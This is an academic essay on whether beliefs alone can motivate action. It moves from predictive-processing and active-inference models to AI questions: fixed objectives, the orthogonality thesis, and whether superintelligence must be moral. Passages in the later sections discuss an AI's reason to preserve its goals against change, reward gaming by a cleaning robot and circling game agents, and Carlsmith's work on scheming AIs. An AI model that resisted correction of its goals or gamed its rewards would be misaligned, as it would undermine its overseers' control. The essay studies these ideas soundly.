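Colombo's idea that brains are prediction machines comes from predictive processing, a group of theories on which the brain constantly predicts the signals it will receive and works to reduce its prediction errors. Some defenders think this explains all of perception, thought and action. If they are right, people can act on a prediction without a separate desire, and predictions seem much closer to beliefs than to desires.

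The brain can reduce an error in two ways. If Joan glances at the bookcase expecting to see the guest and he isn't there, her brain can revise its prediction. It can also make a prediction come true by moving her body. On this theory, when she reaches for a glass, her brain predicts the signals it would get from her arm if her hand were already on the glass. The prediction is false at first, and her reflexes correct the error by moving her hand. The neuroscientist Karl Friston, who developed much of the theory, calls this active inference.

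In *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (2020), Yon, Heyes and Press discuss a hungry rat that presses a lever. We would normally say that the rat wants food and believes that pressing will produce it. According to predictive processing, the rat expects not to be hungry in the future, and therefore expects itself to press. Its empty stomach conflicts with the prediction that it won't be hungry, and pressing the lever is one way to remove this error. The rat could also remove it by accepting that it will stay hungry, so it presses only if its brain gives the prediction more weight than the signals from its stomach. Defenders of the theory call this weight "precision".

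In *Beyond desire?*, the philosopher Andy Clark (2020) describes desires as webs of prior "beliefs" that shape a person's predictions, some of which bring about actions. A single kind of state then serves as both belief and desire, much as in the theory of besires. But philosophers proposed besires mainly to explain moral judgment, whereas Clark's account covers motivation in general.

### Why not sit in a dark room?

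A creature that only reduced prediction error could, it seems, find a dark, silent room, predict darkness and silence, and never be wrong again. People don't do this, and critics say that predictive processing can't explain why without attributing desires to them.

Defenders reply that the creature predicts its own body as well as the room. It expects a full stomach and a temperature of about 37°C, and goes on expecting them whatever it observes. As it gets hungry in the dark, its prediction errors grow, and it can reduce them only by going out to eat. In *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum call this version of the theory "optimistic" because the creature predicts what is good for it. It must also expect to find food, even where there is very little. The paper quotes Wanja Wiese's description of such expectations as "systematic misrepresentations of the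 environment".

This reply explains why the creature leaves the room, but it gives the prediction of a full stomach both of the tendencies that Smith attributes to desires. The prediction persists while the creature's stomach is empty, and it leads the creature to go out and eat. So the model still seems to include a goal, in the form of a prediction.

Somebody or something also has to make the right predictions resistant to contrary evidence. In a 2009 simulation, Friston and colleagues first showed an agent the correct sequence of movements without letting it intervene. They then let it act, and it reproduced the sequence it had learnt to expect. The agent had no reward signal, but the researchers had decided which sequence was correct. Evolution could set an animal's predictions about hunger and temperature. It is harder to see what would make Joan expect a stranger at a party to have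 company when she can see that the stranger is alone.

### Whether one prediction can do both jobs

Yon and colleagues object that one state can't be a belief and a desire at the same time. Suppose your hand is by your side and you want it on a mug. A single prediction that represents your hand as already on the mug can't also represent where your hand actually is. Defenders of these models therefore say that the brain turns down the weight, or precision, of incoming signals until the movement is finished. But people can watch their own movements and correct them midway, for instance when something disturbs a reach. Precision is also zero-sum. Giving a prediction more weight gives less to the evidence against it, so the more a prediction works as a desire, the less it can work as a belief that responds to evidence.

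This objection is good against the claim that one prediction does both jobs, but less effective against Clark's webs, because a web can contain one prediction that moves the hand and another that keeps track of it. Bromwich answered Smith's worry about besires in a similar way, by saying that the two tendencies can concern different contents. But if some predictions track the world and others resist it and cause action, a Humean can call the former beliefs and the latter desires. The Humean theory requires beliefs and desires to be distinct states, but it doesn't require the brain to make them from different materials. Yon and colleagues make this point by comparing them to concrete and glass, which both come from sand.

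They also mention people with addictions, who may expect a drug to be unrewarding and still feel compelled to take it, and people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who feel strong urges to do things they believe will have no effect. Clark could say that these people make conflicting predictions, such as one about what the drug will be like and another about taking it. This describes the conflict, but it again separates predictions that inform the person from predictions that motivate her.

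Junker and colleagues describe a more difficult problem, which the philosopher Colin Klein presented in 2020. Suppose a woman drinks because she predicts, "When I am thirsty, I drink water." The prediction has to resist evidence in order to drive action. Otherwise, if she went thirsty for a long time without finding water, she might conclude that she is not someone who drinks when thirsty, and stop looking. But the prediction also has to give way when she learns that the water is contaminated, or she couldn't learn what is worth doing.

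She could have a more complicated prediction, "Unless the water is contaminated, I drink when I am thirsty." But she would also need an exception for every other situation in which drinking would be a bad idea, and many of these before she had ever been in the situation. Klein thinks a Humean explains this more easily. The woman's beliefs respond to evidence in the ordinary way, and when she hears about the water, she starts to prefer drinks from a shop.

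The contaminated water may not be the best example, though. A defender of optimistic predictions can say that the woman stubbornly predicts that she will be healthy and not thirsty, and has an ordinary, revisable belief that tap water will help. Only that belief changes when she hears about the contamination. Humeans explain many such changes the same way, by keeping the end fixed and revising a belief about the means.

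Klein's problem is harder to avoid when someone stops valuing a thing for its own sake. Dickinson looked for watermelon in Sicily until he bit into a piece and found it disgusting. If he was looking because of a persistent prediction that he would enjoy watermelon, that prediction lasted through a whole morning without any but changed after a single bite. Something must allow the taste, but not the lack of watermelon, to revise the prediction. It is natural to call this a response to how good the watermelon is rather than to how likely he is to eat it.

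A defender of these models could say that the rats that ran to the salt lever were born predicting a normal level of salt in the body, with a built-in link between a salty taste and a return to that level. This is plausible for salt, which every rat needs, and it would explain why they approached the lever without tasting the salt again. But the same prediction did not make them approach the lever the day before, when they were not deficient, so their need for salt would still contribute something to their behavior that their learning about the lever did not.

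Junker and colleagues also argue that optimistic predictions can't explain how a donkey chooses between two equally attractive bales of hay, since the two predictions would be equally precise. But a donkey with equally strong desires for both bales has the same difficulty, so this argument doesn't favour the Humean side. Some philosophers would add an intention, a further state that settles the choice.

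### Plans scored against preferred outcomes

In 2015 Friston and colleagues introduced a different kind of model, in which an agent compares possible plans before acting. Junker and colleagues call it "preference" predictive processing and argue that it is Humean, although many of its defenders still describe everything in it as a belief.

The agent gives each plan a score called its expected free energy. "Free energy" is a technical measure of how badly an agent's model fits what it observes, and the expected version applies to observations the agent hasn't made yet. In its simplest form,

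expected free energy = risk + ambiguity.

Risk measures how far the outcomes that the agent expects from a plan differ from the outcomes it prefers. Ambiguity measures how uncertain its observations would still be if it knew which state of the world it was in, so a plan scores badly if it leads somewhere the agent can't see clearly. Lower scores are better. Both what the agent expects and what it prefers take the form of probabilities. If Q is the probability of an outcome on a given plan, and P is the probability that represents the agent's preference for that outcome, the risk is the sum, over all outcomes, of

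Q × ln(Q/P).

Suppose an agent in a cold house has preferred outcomes of 0.9 warm and 0.1 cold. It expects that lighting the stove would give 0.8 warm and 0.2 cold, and that sitting by the window would give 0.3 warm and 0.7 cold. The risks are

- stove: 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.04
- window: 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.9) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.1) ≈ 1.03

If the plans are equally ambiguous, the agent will favour the stove. In the standard models, the probability of choosing a plan falls exponentially as its score rises. With only these two plans and nothing else to consider, the agent would choose the stove about 73 per cent of the time.

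The agent now has two distributions over the same outcomes. It expects a 0.3 chance of warmth by the window and prefers a 0.9 chance. If it learns that the window is draughtier than it thought, the 0.3 will fall but the 0.9 will stay the same. Junker and colleagues describe an agent that prefers seeing red but lives where everything is blue. It learns to expect blue but still prefers red. The usual computer implementation stores the agent's information about its surroundings in two tables of numbers, A and B, and its preferences in a third, C. Learning about the surroundings changes A and B but normally doesn't change C.

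Defenders of the theory sometimes deny that C contains desires. In a 2022 textbook, Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston wrote that an agent that prefers a certain plan just believes it will follow that plan and observe certain things. Junker and colleagues reply that "belief" in this literature means only a probability distribution. Whether a distribution should change to fit the world depends on how the agent uses it, and the agent uses C as a standard for judging plans. This seems right, because if the 0.9 were a belief about how warm the house will be, a week of cold should lower it.

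However, the number behaves oddly for a desire. Suppose the agent could also get into a heated bed, which is certain to be warm. The risk of this plan is ln(1/0.9), or about 0.11, which is worse than the stove's 0.04, even though the stove may leave the agent cold. The risk is lowest when the chances of being warm and cold match the preferred 0.9 and 0.1, and the bed overshoots. Most people who want to be warm would take the bed. The oddity disappears if the preference is extreme enough. With preferred outcomes of 0.999 and 0.001, the bed scores about 0.001 and the stove about 0.88. Writing a goal as a probability therefore keeps the goal but can change what the agent is trying to achieve.

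### Recent work on where preferences come from

Ryan Smith, Maxwell Ramstead and Alex Kiefer argued in 2022 that some terms in the expected free energy formula play the role of desires in the everyday sense. Junker and colleagues agree, but add that a desire should also have its own way of changing. They therefore examine a 2021 model by Noor Sajid and colleagues, in which agents learnt their preferences from experience by the same rule they used to learn about the world. The agents came to prefer whatever they had observed most often. When they met obstacles more often than the intended goal, they learnt to seek out obstacles.

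Junker and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent in an Italian village that orders at random from the only restaurant's menu. It chooses spaghetti slightly more often than other dishes, concludes that it enjoys spaghetti, and eats it for the rest of its life. It has no way to learn which dishes taste good. Its preferences and expectations also respond to the same evidence, so it will end up wanting exactly what it expects, even if it stores the two in separate tables.

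Junker and colleagues conclude that defenders of predictive processing must either keep a theory with only one kind of state, which leaves some motivation unexplained, or explain more by adding states that work like desires. This is a strong argument about which models are useful, but it doesn't establish that human brains contain anything like the C table, because the researchers who built these agents decided to give them one.

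Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, compare specifying an agent's preferences to designing a reward function. Their agents had to get from one corner of a three-by-three grid to the opposite corner, and differed only in their preferences. Some preferred a particular square at each step along a route, while others preferred only the final corner. All ten agents with strong preferences for each step reached the corner in every episode from the eighth onwards, but they learnt less about the rest of the grid. Agents that preferred only the final corner made more mistakes and eventually discovered all six routes.

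The goal was therefore a separate part of each agent, but it affected what the agent came to believe, because agents with different goals went to different places. A Humean can accept this. For example, Joan may know more about the guest than the other woman does because she wanted to talk to him. But testing whether two agents differ only in their goals is harder when a difference in goals soon produces a difference in beliefs.

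Beliefs also affected the agents' choices in an unexpected way. Some agents without intermediate goals gave good scores to plans that led nowhere useful, because they had rarely tried them. This follows from the formula. In the cold house, if the agent thinks an unexplored cellar is equally likely to be warm or cold, the cellar has a risk of about 0.51, only half that of the window. When the agent learns that the cellar is probably cold, its risk rises.

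Friston helped write a paper that takes the Humean side. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, say that the theory "explicitly preserves" the structure of belief and desire, since an agent can believe it is in one state while preferring an outcome it hasn't reached. This departs considerably from a view Friston has at least sometimes endorsed, that the theory leaves a "desert landscape" with no goals or rewards.

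Wilson and colleagues' example is harder for Humeans to explain than the paper suggests. An agent is in a T-shaped maze with cheese at the end of one arm and a shock at the end of the other, and it can't leave an arm once it has entered. It can also go to a cue that reveals where the cheese is. The agent can plan only one step ahead, so it can't choose the cue as a way of getting the cheese later. It still goes to the cue because the formula favors actions that reduce uncertainty, not because it prefers cheese or dislikes shocks.

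A Humean can say that the agent wants information, and that this desire is in the scoring rule rather than the C table. That is reasonable in the broad sense of "desire", but it means that a list of an agent's preferred outcomes may leave out some of what it wants. An anti-Humean might say instead that the agent's uncertainty moved it, with no desire distinct from its beliefs. But a different agent could have the same uncertainty and ignore it, if its designers had left the information term out of the scoring rule.

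The preprint *Born to Act* does not accept the Humean reading. It argues that the division between belief and desire is unnecessary, and treats desire as a chain of inferences that starts with how the agent's feelings are changing and ends with how much confidence the agent gives to particular plans. This could explain how feelings lead an agent to favour one action over another. But a Humean will ask why inferring that one feels bad should lead to plans for feeling better rather than worse. If the answer is that the agent is built to seek better feelings, then it still has a goal, contained in the way its inferences are connected.

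Friston's more general "free energy principle" doesn't settle the disagreement. It holds that anything that keeps itself in existence will appear to predict its surroundings, which Yon and colleagues note covers bacteria and birch trees as well as brains. Junker and colleagues point out that the principle may only redescribe such systems. If so, it is compatible with many mechanisms, with or without desires, much as one set of choices is compatible with many combinations of beliefs and utilities.

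### Doing what a person like me would do

In Clark's and Friston's theories, an agent predicts what it will sense. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), by Joel Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, proposes that people predict what someone in their position would do, and then do it. It models a person as if she had a language model in her head, a network that continues a text by repeatedly predicting the next word. The central question, "what does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?", comes from James March and Johan Olsen. Before answering it, the person works out what kind of situation she is in and what kind of person she is.

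In their example, Alice has two sentences in mind, "Alice is hungry" and "Alice likes to eat apples". She sees an apple and a banana. The network predicts that Alice will eat the apple, and this prediction serves as her decision because her own brain made it. If she remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save him the apple, the network predicts that she will probably eat the banana instead. Remembering that eating apples is forbidden has the same effect, but it also affects what she does on other occasions.

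This fits Joan quite well. She sees a guest on his own, thinks of herself as someone who looks after people at parties, and goes over because that is what such a person does. She doesn't need to calculate how much she would value his being at ease.

Leibo and colleagues claim that their theory can explain everything that theories of reward and utility explain, without any number that stands for reward. To show this, they imagine giving the network a text that begins "The goal of game G is to maximize r" and later contains a question about what a player will do next. A powerful enough network will continue the text with the move that maximises r, so it can imitate any agent that maximises a reward.

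The argument shows that the network needs no built-in reward, but the goal is in the text instead. If the first sentence said to minimise r, the same network would choose a different move. Similarly, if we replace "Alice likes to eat apples" with "Alice likes to eat bananas", she will probably take the banana, although she is just as hungry and sees the same fruit.

It is less clear whether the sentence about apples is a desire. In the model, it has the same form as the sentence that apples are forbidden, and Alice could learn or forget either in the same way. It differs in being about what she likes. This is close to Gregory's view that desires are beliefs about a certain subject, although he takes that subject to be reasons rather than oneself. An anti-Humean could therefore say that Alice's beliefs about the fruit and about what sort of person she is are enough to move her.

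A Humean can reply that the network not only stores these beliefs but also turns a prediction about Alice into Alice's action. Someone else might predict just as confidently that Alice will eat the apple, and their hand wouldn't move. But this extra step has no goal of its own and would work the same way for someone who hated apples. It is more like Friedrich's capacity for rational agency than like a desire for fruit. If so, the model is a possible agent whose self-description leads to action without a separate desire for that particular end.

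But the network has preferences of its own. Leibo and colleagues assume that it has already learnt from a huge amount of text and that its choices "reflect reasonably sensible and stable preferences". People with desires wrote that text, so even when nothing in Alice's mind mentions her tastes, the network will still tend to give her food that a hungry person would want. Leibo and colleagues also describe how a memory that she often uses can become part of the network. Deleting the original memory would then no longer change what she does. Her goal would still exist, but there may be no single sentence or table in which to find it.

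Leibo and colleagues think that their theory is simpler than its rivals because nobody has to specify a reward function. They add that it explains where preferences come from. Someone who wonders what kind of person she is may remember many occasions of happily listening to Mongolian folk music and conclude that she likes it. The agent that decided it enjoyed spaghetti reasoned in a similar way, but it had only a record of what it had eaten, while her memories include how much she enjoyed the music. If her conclusion depends on that enjoyment, the theory has explained how she formed a lasting preference by relying on an earlier liking.

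It is also hard to say which theory is simpler. This one leaves out the reward function but adds a network that already encodes what people want and do in most situations. In any case, a Humean doesn't need to defend a single numerical reward. Leibo and colleagues allow that people have goals, such as making money or becoming famous, that depend on their roles and change with the situation. Those goals would count as desires in Davidson's sense. Their argument is therefore mainly against reward theories, and much less against the view that action needs a desire.

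### When the goal decides what counts as a situation

Alice's model first classifies her situation and then determines what to do, as if the classification didn't depend on what she wants. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) deny that the two are independent. In reinforcement learning, a designer usually describes an agent's possible states first and then adds a reward function to evaluate them. Amir and colleagues think that for people and animals, both the description and the evaluation come from the goal. The state of the traffic signal matters to someone crossing a road, while someone trying to hail a taxi on the same road needs to know which vehicles are taxis and whether they are free.

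Amir and colleagues take the idea from Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century. He held that different objects count as cups because they all serve the purpose of drinking, and that apart from such purposes nothing makes them alike. Amir and colleagues turn this into a definition. An "experience" is a sequence of actions and observations, and a goal is a ranking of probability distributions over experiences. If the goal ranks two distributions equally, they belong to the same "telic" state, from the Greek word for an end.

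Suppose you can walk to a park by several routes. If you care only about getting there, you can treat all the routes as one state. If you also want a coffee, you have to distinguish the routes that pass your favourite café from those that don't. Wanting coffee changes how you divide up your options, even though you have learnt nothing new about the streets.

This is the closest any of these models comes to McDowell's denial that people share a neutral conception of a situation and then add desires to it. Joan and the other woman may have seen the same room, but if only Joan cares whether people are left out, only she may have the category "a guest with nobody to talk to." An observer who described the party in the same terms for both women, then asked what each wanted, could miss this difference.

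But the mathematical definition of a telic state starts with the goal, a ranking of experiences, and uses it to group those experiences. Amir and colleagues also assume, for simplicity, that the agent has a fixed model of its environment, which determines how likely each experience is given how the agent acts. A hungry rat and a thirsty rat could have the same model of a maze but rank the paths through it differently, and so group them into different states. What the agent expects is therefore still separate from what it prefers, but the separation is now between the model and the ranking from which the agent constructs its states.

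A Humean could accept nearly all of this. Sinhababu already says that desires direct attention, and he could easily add that they affect which categories people use. McDowell's view requires that a person's understanding and her wanting be inseparable, or at least that the understanding come first. A model that supported him would have to let an agent acquire a new ranking by learning to see its situation differently. Amir and colleagues describe how a goal produces a way of seeing, but their definition includes no rule for the reverse.

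## What is assumed in saying that a learned agent has a fixed objective

In most of the models just described, researchers chose the agent's goal and wrote it into the program. Developers who train an AI system usually choose only a reward function, which scores what the system does. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside the system to improve the scores. People who say that the finished system has an "objective" may mean the reward function, a goal that sums up its behavior, or a goal represented inside it.

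Suppose engineers train a cleaning robot by giving it a point whenever a sensor registers something falling into its bin. The rule for giving points is part of the training program, and the robot may contain nothing that represents it. After training, the robot will behave the same way whether or not anyone is still counting points. If the engineers say this objective stayed fixed, they mean they didn't edit the rule. Humeans and anti-Humeans can both accept this, because it is a fact about the training and not about how the robot works.

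The robot's owner is more likely to mean that it is trying to get the floor clean. She has seen it go round chairs to reach crumbs and turn back for a wrapper it dropped, and assuming it has this goal helps her predict what it will do. Her predictions might be worse if she relied on the reward function. Tipping out the bin and collecting the same rubbish again would earn more points, but the robot may never do this if it didn't try it during training. Her description separates the robot's goal from its information about the room, but it can be useful even if nothing inside the robot is divided that way.

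*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that attributing goals to a system shows only how well a formal model fits the system, and never measures anything objective. One problem is how finely to describe the goal. A tennis player who wants to win and one who wants to win by a certain margin may play the same way in many matches. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that we can usually guess what drives an animal, such as hunger or fear, and work out its beliefs from there. With a language model, we are often unsure of both the drives and the beliefs, so many combinations of the two fit its behavior, as they did with Joan's choices.

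An engineer might also mean that something inside the robot represents a clean floor and guides its plans. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes goals in roughly this way, as mental states that steer behavior towards whatever is likely to achieve them. Calling an internal goal fixed means that it would stay the same while the robot learnt that crumbs collect under the sofa or that the kitchen had moved. Unless somebody has tested this, it does assume that the robot's beliefs and goals can vary independently. The goal might instead be spread through everything the robot has learnt about rooms, so that nobody could change one without changing the other. Or the goal might be separate from the robot's beliefs but not fixed, because the robot keeps a separate record of it and rewrites that record whenever it learns more about what its owner values.

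The different meanings of "fixed objective" are easy to confuse. If engineers rewarded a robot for collecting rubbish, the reward function is evidence that the robot wants to collect rubbish. But it doesn't follow that the robot does want this, or that it will go on wanting it whatever it learns.

### Whether any goal can go with any intelligence

Many arguments about the dangers of AI rely on what the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), called the orthogonality thesis. It holds that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle go with nearly any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. A highly intelligent machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach or making as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom allowed a few exceptions. A very simple machine may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent machine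 that strongly wants to be stupid may not remain intelligent for long.

The orthogonality thesis is about which agents could exist. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses it to make the modest point that training a very capable system doesn't guarantee that the system will care about human welfare. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that people often read it as the much stronger claim that intelligence and goals are almost unrelated in practice. In an informal poll, 14 of 16 people chose an answer of this stronger kind, although the wording may have confused some of them.

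Bostrom noticed that the Humean theory would support his orthogonality thesis. Someone might object that a sufficiently intelligent machine would find out what is good, and that this belief would move it to act well. The objection fails if beliefs never motivate by themselves. But Bostrom denied that his thesis depends on the Humean theory. He thought that even if some beliefs do motivate, a machine could have a standing desire strong enough to outweigh them. For example, it might come to believe that destroying a town is wrong, and this belief might give it some motivation to stop, but not enough to keep it from turning the town into paperclips.

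This is a good reply to anti-Humeans who think that motivating beliefs exist alongside ordinary desires like hunger. It works less well against McDowell's idea of silencing. On his view, a machine that understood the town's situation as a virtuous person would wouldn't treat paperclips as a reason to destroy the town, however much it usually liked them. Gregory's view raises a different problem, because if desires are beliefs about reasons, the machine's desire for paperclips is a belief that it has reason to make them, and we might expect a very intelligent machine to notice if that belief was false. So Bostrom has to assume that the machine has at least one strong desire that would survive whatever it learnt. Something like the Humean theory must be true of that desire, though he doesn't need the whole theory.

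Bostrom also suggested that a machine could be extremely intelligent without acquiring any of the beliefs that motivate. By "intelligence" he meant skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, and who would therefore choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit thought this man irrational. Bostrom replied that the man might still be excellent at planning, and so highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense. Similarly, a machine might plan superbly but lack whatever ability it takes to grasp moral facts.

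A critic can object that Bostrom assumes intelligence and goals are independent when he defines intelligence as skill at reaching goals, whatever they are. The objection is partly right, because the definition ensures that nobody counts as less intelligent just for wanting something silly. But it doesn't ensure that every goal can be combined with great skill. Perhaps nothing could predict human beings really well without coming to understand them in a way that changed what it wanted. Bostrom's thesis would then be false even on his own definition, so he also has to claim that the beliefs a skilled planner needs don't restrict what its final goal can be.

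Even this claim doesn't divide any one machine into beliefs and goals. One machine could pursue paperclips and another human welfare, with equal skill, even if knowledge and goal were so entangled in each that nobody could alter one alone. Bostrom came close to saying this when he suggested that the thesis might hold for machines too alien to have beliefs and desires at all. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, which defends the thesis, repeats that it could be true whether or not Hume was right. Bostrom seems correct on this point, but it also limits what the thesis can show, because a claim that some machine has a fixed objective is about how that machine would change, not about which other machines are possible.

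Bostrom argued separately that intelligent agents would try to keep their final goals. If a machine that wants paperclips stops wanting them, there will probably be fewer paperclips, so its present goal gives it a reason to prevent the change. He mentioned exceptions, such as an agent that takes on a new goal so that others will trust its promises. But an agent can have a reason to prevent a change without being able to. Joan didn't choose to care about the guest as a way to serve her existing aims. If understanding his situation was enough to give her a new end, something similar could happen to a machine before it could resist.

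### Would a very intelligent machine have to be moral?

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers presented the question of machine values as a disagreement between Hume and Immanuel Kant. On the Humean view, a system can have any values at all, however intelligent and rational it is. On the Kantian view, some values are more rational than others, and a fully rational being would be fully moral. If greater intelligence also brought greater rationality, machines far more intelligent than us would then be far more moral too. Chalmers leaned towards Hume but wasn't certain. He noted that people who discuss AI tend to assume a design in which goals are independent of reasoning about facts and means. He thought such designs were certainly possible, at least for limited systems, but that it wasn't obvious that every AI, or human beings, worked this way.

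A Kantian outcome, in which very intelligent machines agree on the correct values, might not be good for us. *What might superintelligences value?* (Oxford University Press, 2015) points out that the machines could find that these values have little to do with human beings.

The contrast with Kant also combines a question about normative reasons with one about motivation. Someone could agree with Kantians that wanting only paperclips is irrational and still think that no amount of reasoning would stop a machine that wanted them. Only the second claim matters for whether the machine's goal would stay fixed.

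In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Leonard Dung argues that a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any human, could have immoral goals. He starts with Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon's objection that if people can ask whether their goals are worth pursuing, a superintelligence should be able to do so too, and should see that making paperclips isn't worth it. Peter Railton adds that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation may be linked to learning to respond to its other features, so that a machine couldn't easily become good at one without the other.

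Dung replies that a machine could be better than anyone at working out what it ought to do and still not care about doing it. If all it wants is paperclips, it has no motive to revise that goal, since doing so would usually mean fewer paperclips. This reply assumes that something can motivate a machine only if it contributes to a goal the machine already has. Sinhababu holds much the same principle about people, while Nagel and Friedrich deny it. Dung acknowledges that people seem to revise their final goals. He suggests that humans' real final goals may be drives like those for food and oxygen, which people don't revise, or that machines may be different from us. Neither suggestion rules out a machine whose goals change as it comes to understand more.

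He then considers an argument from Olle Häggström. It assumes that there are objective moral truths, that a superintelligence would know them, and that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it (moral internalism). It seems to follow that a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally. Many specialists in metaethics are sympathetic to the first and third assumptions. In a 2020 survey, about 65 per cent accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths, and about 41 per cent towards internalism.

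Dung answers that internalism only tells us what to *call* a moral judgment. If a machine says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, an internalist will conclude that it wasn't making a genuine moral judgment. As Dung says, this is not comforting. His answer works well against internalism as a claim about concepts, but an anti-Humean may be making a claim about causes. If understanding that a guest is lonely can produce a desire to help him, then a machine that understood people might acquire such desires too. We can't rule this out by defining the word "judgment", because it depends on how the machine works.

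Dung's last argument is that developers can already train AI systems to be excellent at earning almost any reward, including silly ones. Some game-playing systems learned to move in circles forever because that collected points. He concludes that what a system is rewarded for is independent of its skill, and that there is some reason to think a superintelligence's goals are likewise independent of its intelligence. To get from rewards to goals, he uses a thin notion of a goal, on which attributing a goal to a system just describes a pattern in its behavior. In that sense, the circling systems' goal may well be to collect points.

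This supports the orthogonality thesis for fairly simple systems, but it is little evidence that their goals are fixed. The developers varied the reward between training runs and got different systems. They didn't change one system's beliefs and find that its goal stayed the same. Dung leaves open whether developers could produce very broad abilities with just any reward, and whether his argument extends to systems trained in other ways.

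### Practices and standards instead of goals

The views considered so far all assume that an intelligent agent has final goals, and try to explain where those goals come from. *After Orthogonality*, a 2026 essay by Peli Grietzer in The Gradient, argues that rational people don't have final goals and that rational AI systems shouldn't either. In his view, people act rationally by taking part in practices such as mathematics, friendship or craft. A practice includes its own standards for judging what people do in it, and good work by those standards usually helps produce more good work.

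Grietzer's main example is mathematics, which he discusses using an essay by the mathematician Terence Tao. Tao thinks the best mathematics is part of a larger story and leads to further good mathematics. If a mathematician who accepts this were only trying to maximise the total amount of good mathematics, it would be hard to explain why she does this by proving theorems and not by bribing journal editors. But she doesn't value proving theorems only for its own sake either, because she cares whether her work leads anywhere. Grietzer thinks that she promotes mathematics mathematically, with no sharp line between her means and her end. He thinks people value kindness in the same way. Somebody who cares about kindness wants there to be more of it, but tries to bring this about by being kind.

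One could reply that a practice is just a goal under another name. We can describe almost any pattern of choices as maximising some quantity, if we are free to choose the quantity. Grietzer accepts this, and describes a practice this way himself. His agent adds two scores, one for how kind an act is and another, with a lower maximum, for how much kindness it is likely to lead to in the agent's later acts. Suppose the maximum scores are 10 and 3. The agent will prefer an act that scores 7 and 3 to one that scores 8 and 0. But it won't choose an act that scores only 2 for kindness over either of these, however much kindness would follow, because the total can't exceed 5.

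Grietzer replies that the formula is possible but unnatural, and that it hides how the agent thinks. How the kind agent acts is part of what it values, so, unlike an agent with an ordinary goal, it can't evaluate an outcome without asking which of its own actions led there. He also argues that totals such as "the amount of good philosophy" make sense only to someone working within the practice. If Aristotle's philosophy was among the best ever written, someone trying to maximise the total has to decide whether to fill the universe with copies of ancient Greece so that others can write it again, which someone trying to do good philosophy never needs to decide.

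This answer is persuasive against the idea that every rational agent aims at some final state of the world, but less so against the Humean theory. Davidson's pro-attitudes were already attitudes towards *actions*, and wanting to act kindly is a clear example. A Humean can therefore say that Grietzer's agent still has a desire, though an unusual one.

Grietzer's view is harder to reconcile with a fixed objective. A mathematician's idea of what makes mathematics good develops as she learns more of it. We could say that she always had the same goal, to do good mathematics, and only learnt more about what that involves. But knowing that goal would then help us very little in predicting what she will try to do in ten years. If her judgment about which work is worth doing changes along with her knowledge, the phrase "good mathematics" may be the only thing that stays fixed.

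In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) also object to starting with what an agent wants. AI developers often treat people's preferences as basic and represent them by a reward or utility function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that people construct preferences from reasons and from evaluative concepts, such as the idea that a remark would be tactless. A utility function represents the resulting preference but leaves out the thinking behind it. They propose that developers instead build each AI system to meet standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected should agree on these standards.

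Being a good assistant can also be a goal. The proposal describes an agent whose preferences ought to change as its reasons do, so anyone who treats its preferences on one day as its fixed objective has misunderstood how it is meant to work. But the proposal is mainly about what developers should aim for, so it doesn't show whether an evaluative thought can motivate someone by itself.

### Values learnt along with facts

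Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that intelligence needs values to decide what is relevant. A game of chess with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns could go in about 4 × 10^88 ways, more than the number of particles in the universe. The real world offers far more possibilities, so no agent could describe it all neutrally, work out every consequence and only then choose the one it liked best. Animals avoid the problem because their senses and values evolved together, so they notice food and danger and ignore nearly everything else.

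Heylighen thinks language models avoid it in a similar way. They learn to continue human texts, which contain facts and values together. He says that if someone asks a model to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible, it won't propose using human bodies as material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to such systems.

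He is probably right that a useful agent can't be completely neutral about the world, and Amir and colleagues trace the habit of treating states and rewards separately to an old philosophical division between facts and values. But an agent's need for some values to guide its attention doesn't show that it needs ours. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips could learn to notice steel prices and ignore sunsets. It wouldn't have to consider every possibility, since it could rely on rough rules about what usually leads to more paperclips. Even if language models aren't machines of this kind, the thesis is only that such machines could exist.

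Learning two things together also doesn't make them inseparable. Someone may learn French and table manners from the same aunt and later forget only the manners. Heylighen himself says that language models have no goals of their own and take them from the user's request. If so, the same model, with the same knowledge, can pursue different goals for different users. That seems to support the split between belief and desire more than it counts against it, although the model might still bring many of the same learned values to each task.

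### How much goal talk says about the mechanism

Joe Carlsmith, in his report *Scheming AIs*, asks how much people assume when they say that an AI system has goals. They often imagine a "goal slot", which contains what the system is trying to achieve, and a "goal-pursuing engine", which contains its knowledge and its ability to plan. Training could then change the goal and leave the engine the same. Carlsmith calls a system like this cleanly goal-directed. In a messy one, behavior that looks goal-directed comes from a tangle of habits, impulses and rules of thumb, and it is hard to tell which parts are goals and which are beliefs or skills.

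He thinks people are somewhere in between. You can describe an unfamiliar task to someone and she will often work out how to do it, which suggests a general ability to plan for many different ends. But she may also walk past a biscuit jar and find herself taking one, though she hadn't wanted a biscuit until then. A bond trader with good instincts may do better than one who reasons through every trade, although the same instincts would fail in another market. Training that rewards speed in a narrow range of situations could favour such instincts in AI systems too.

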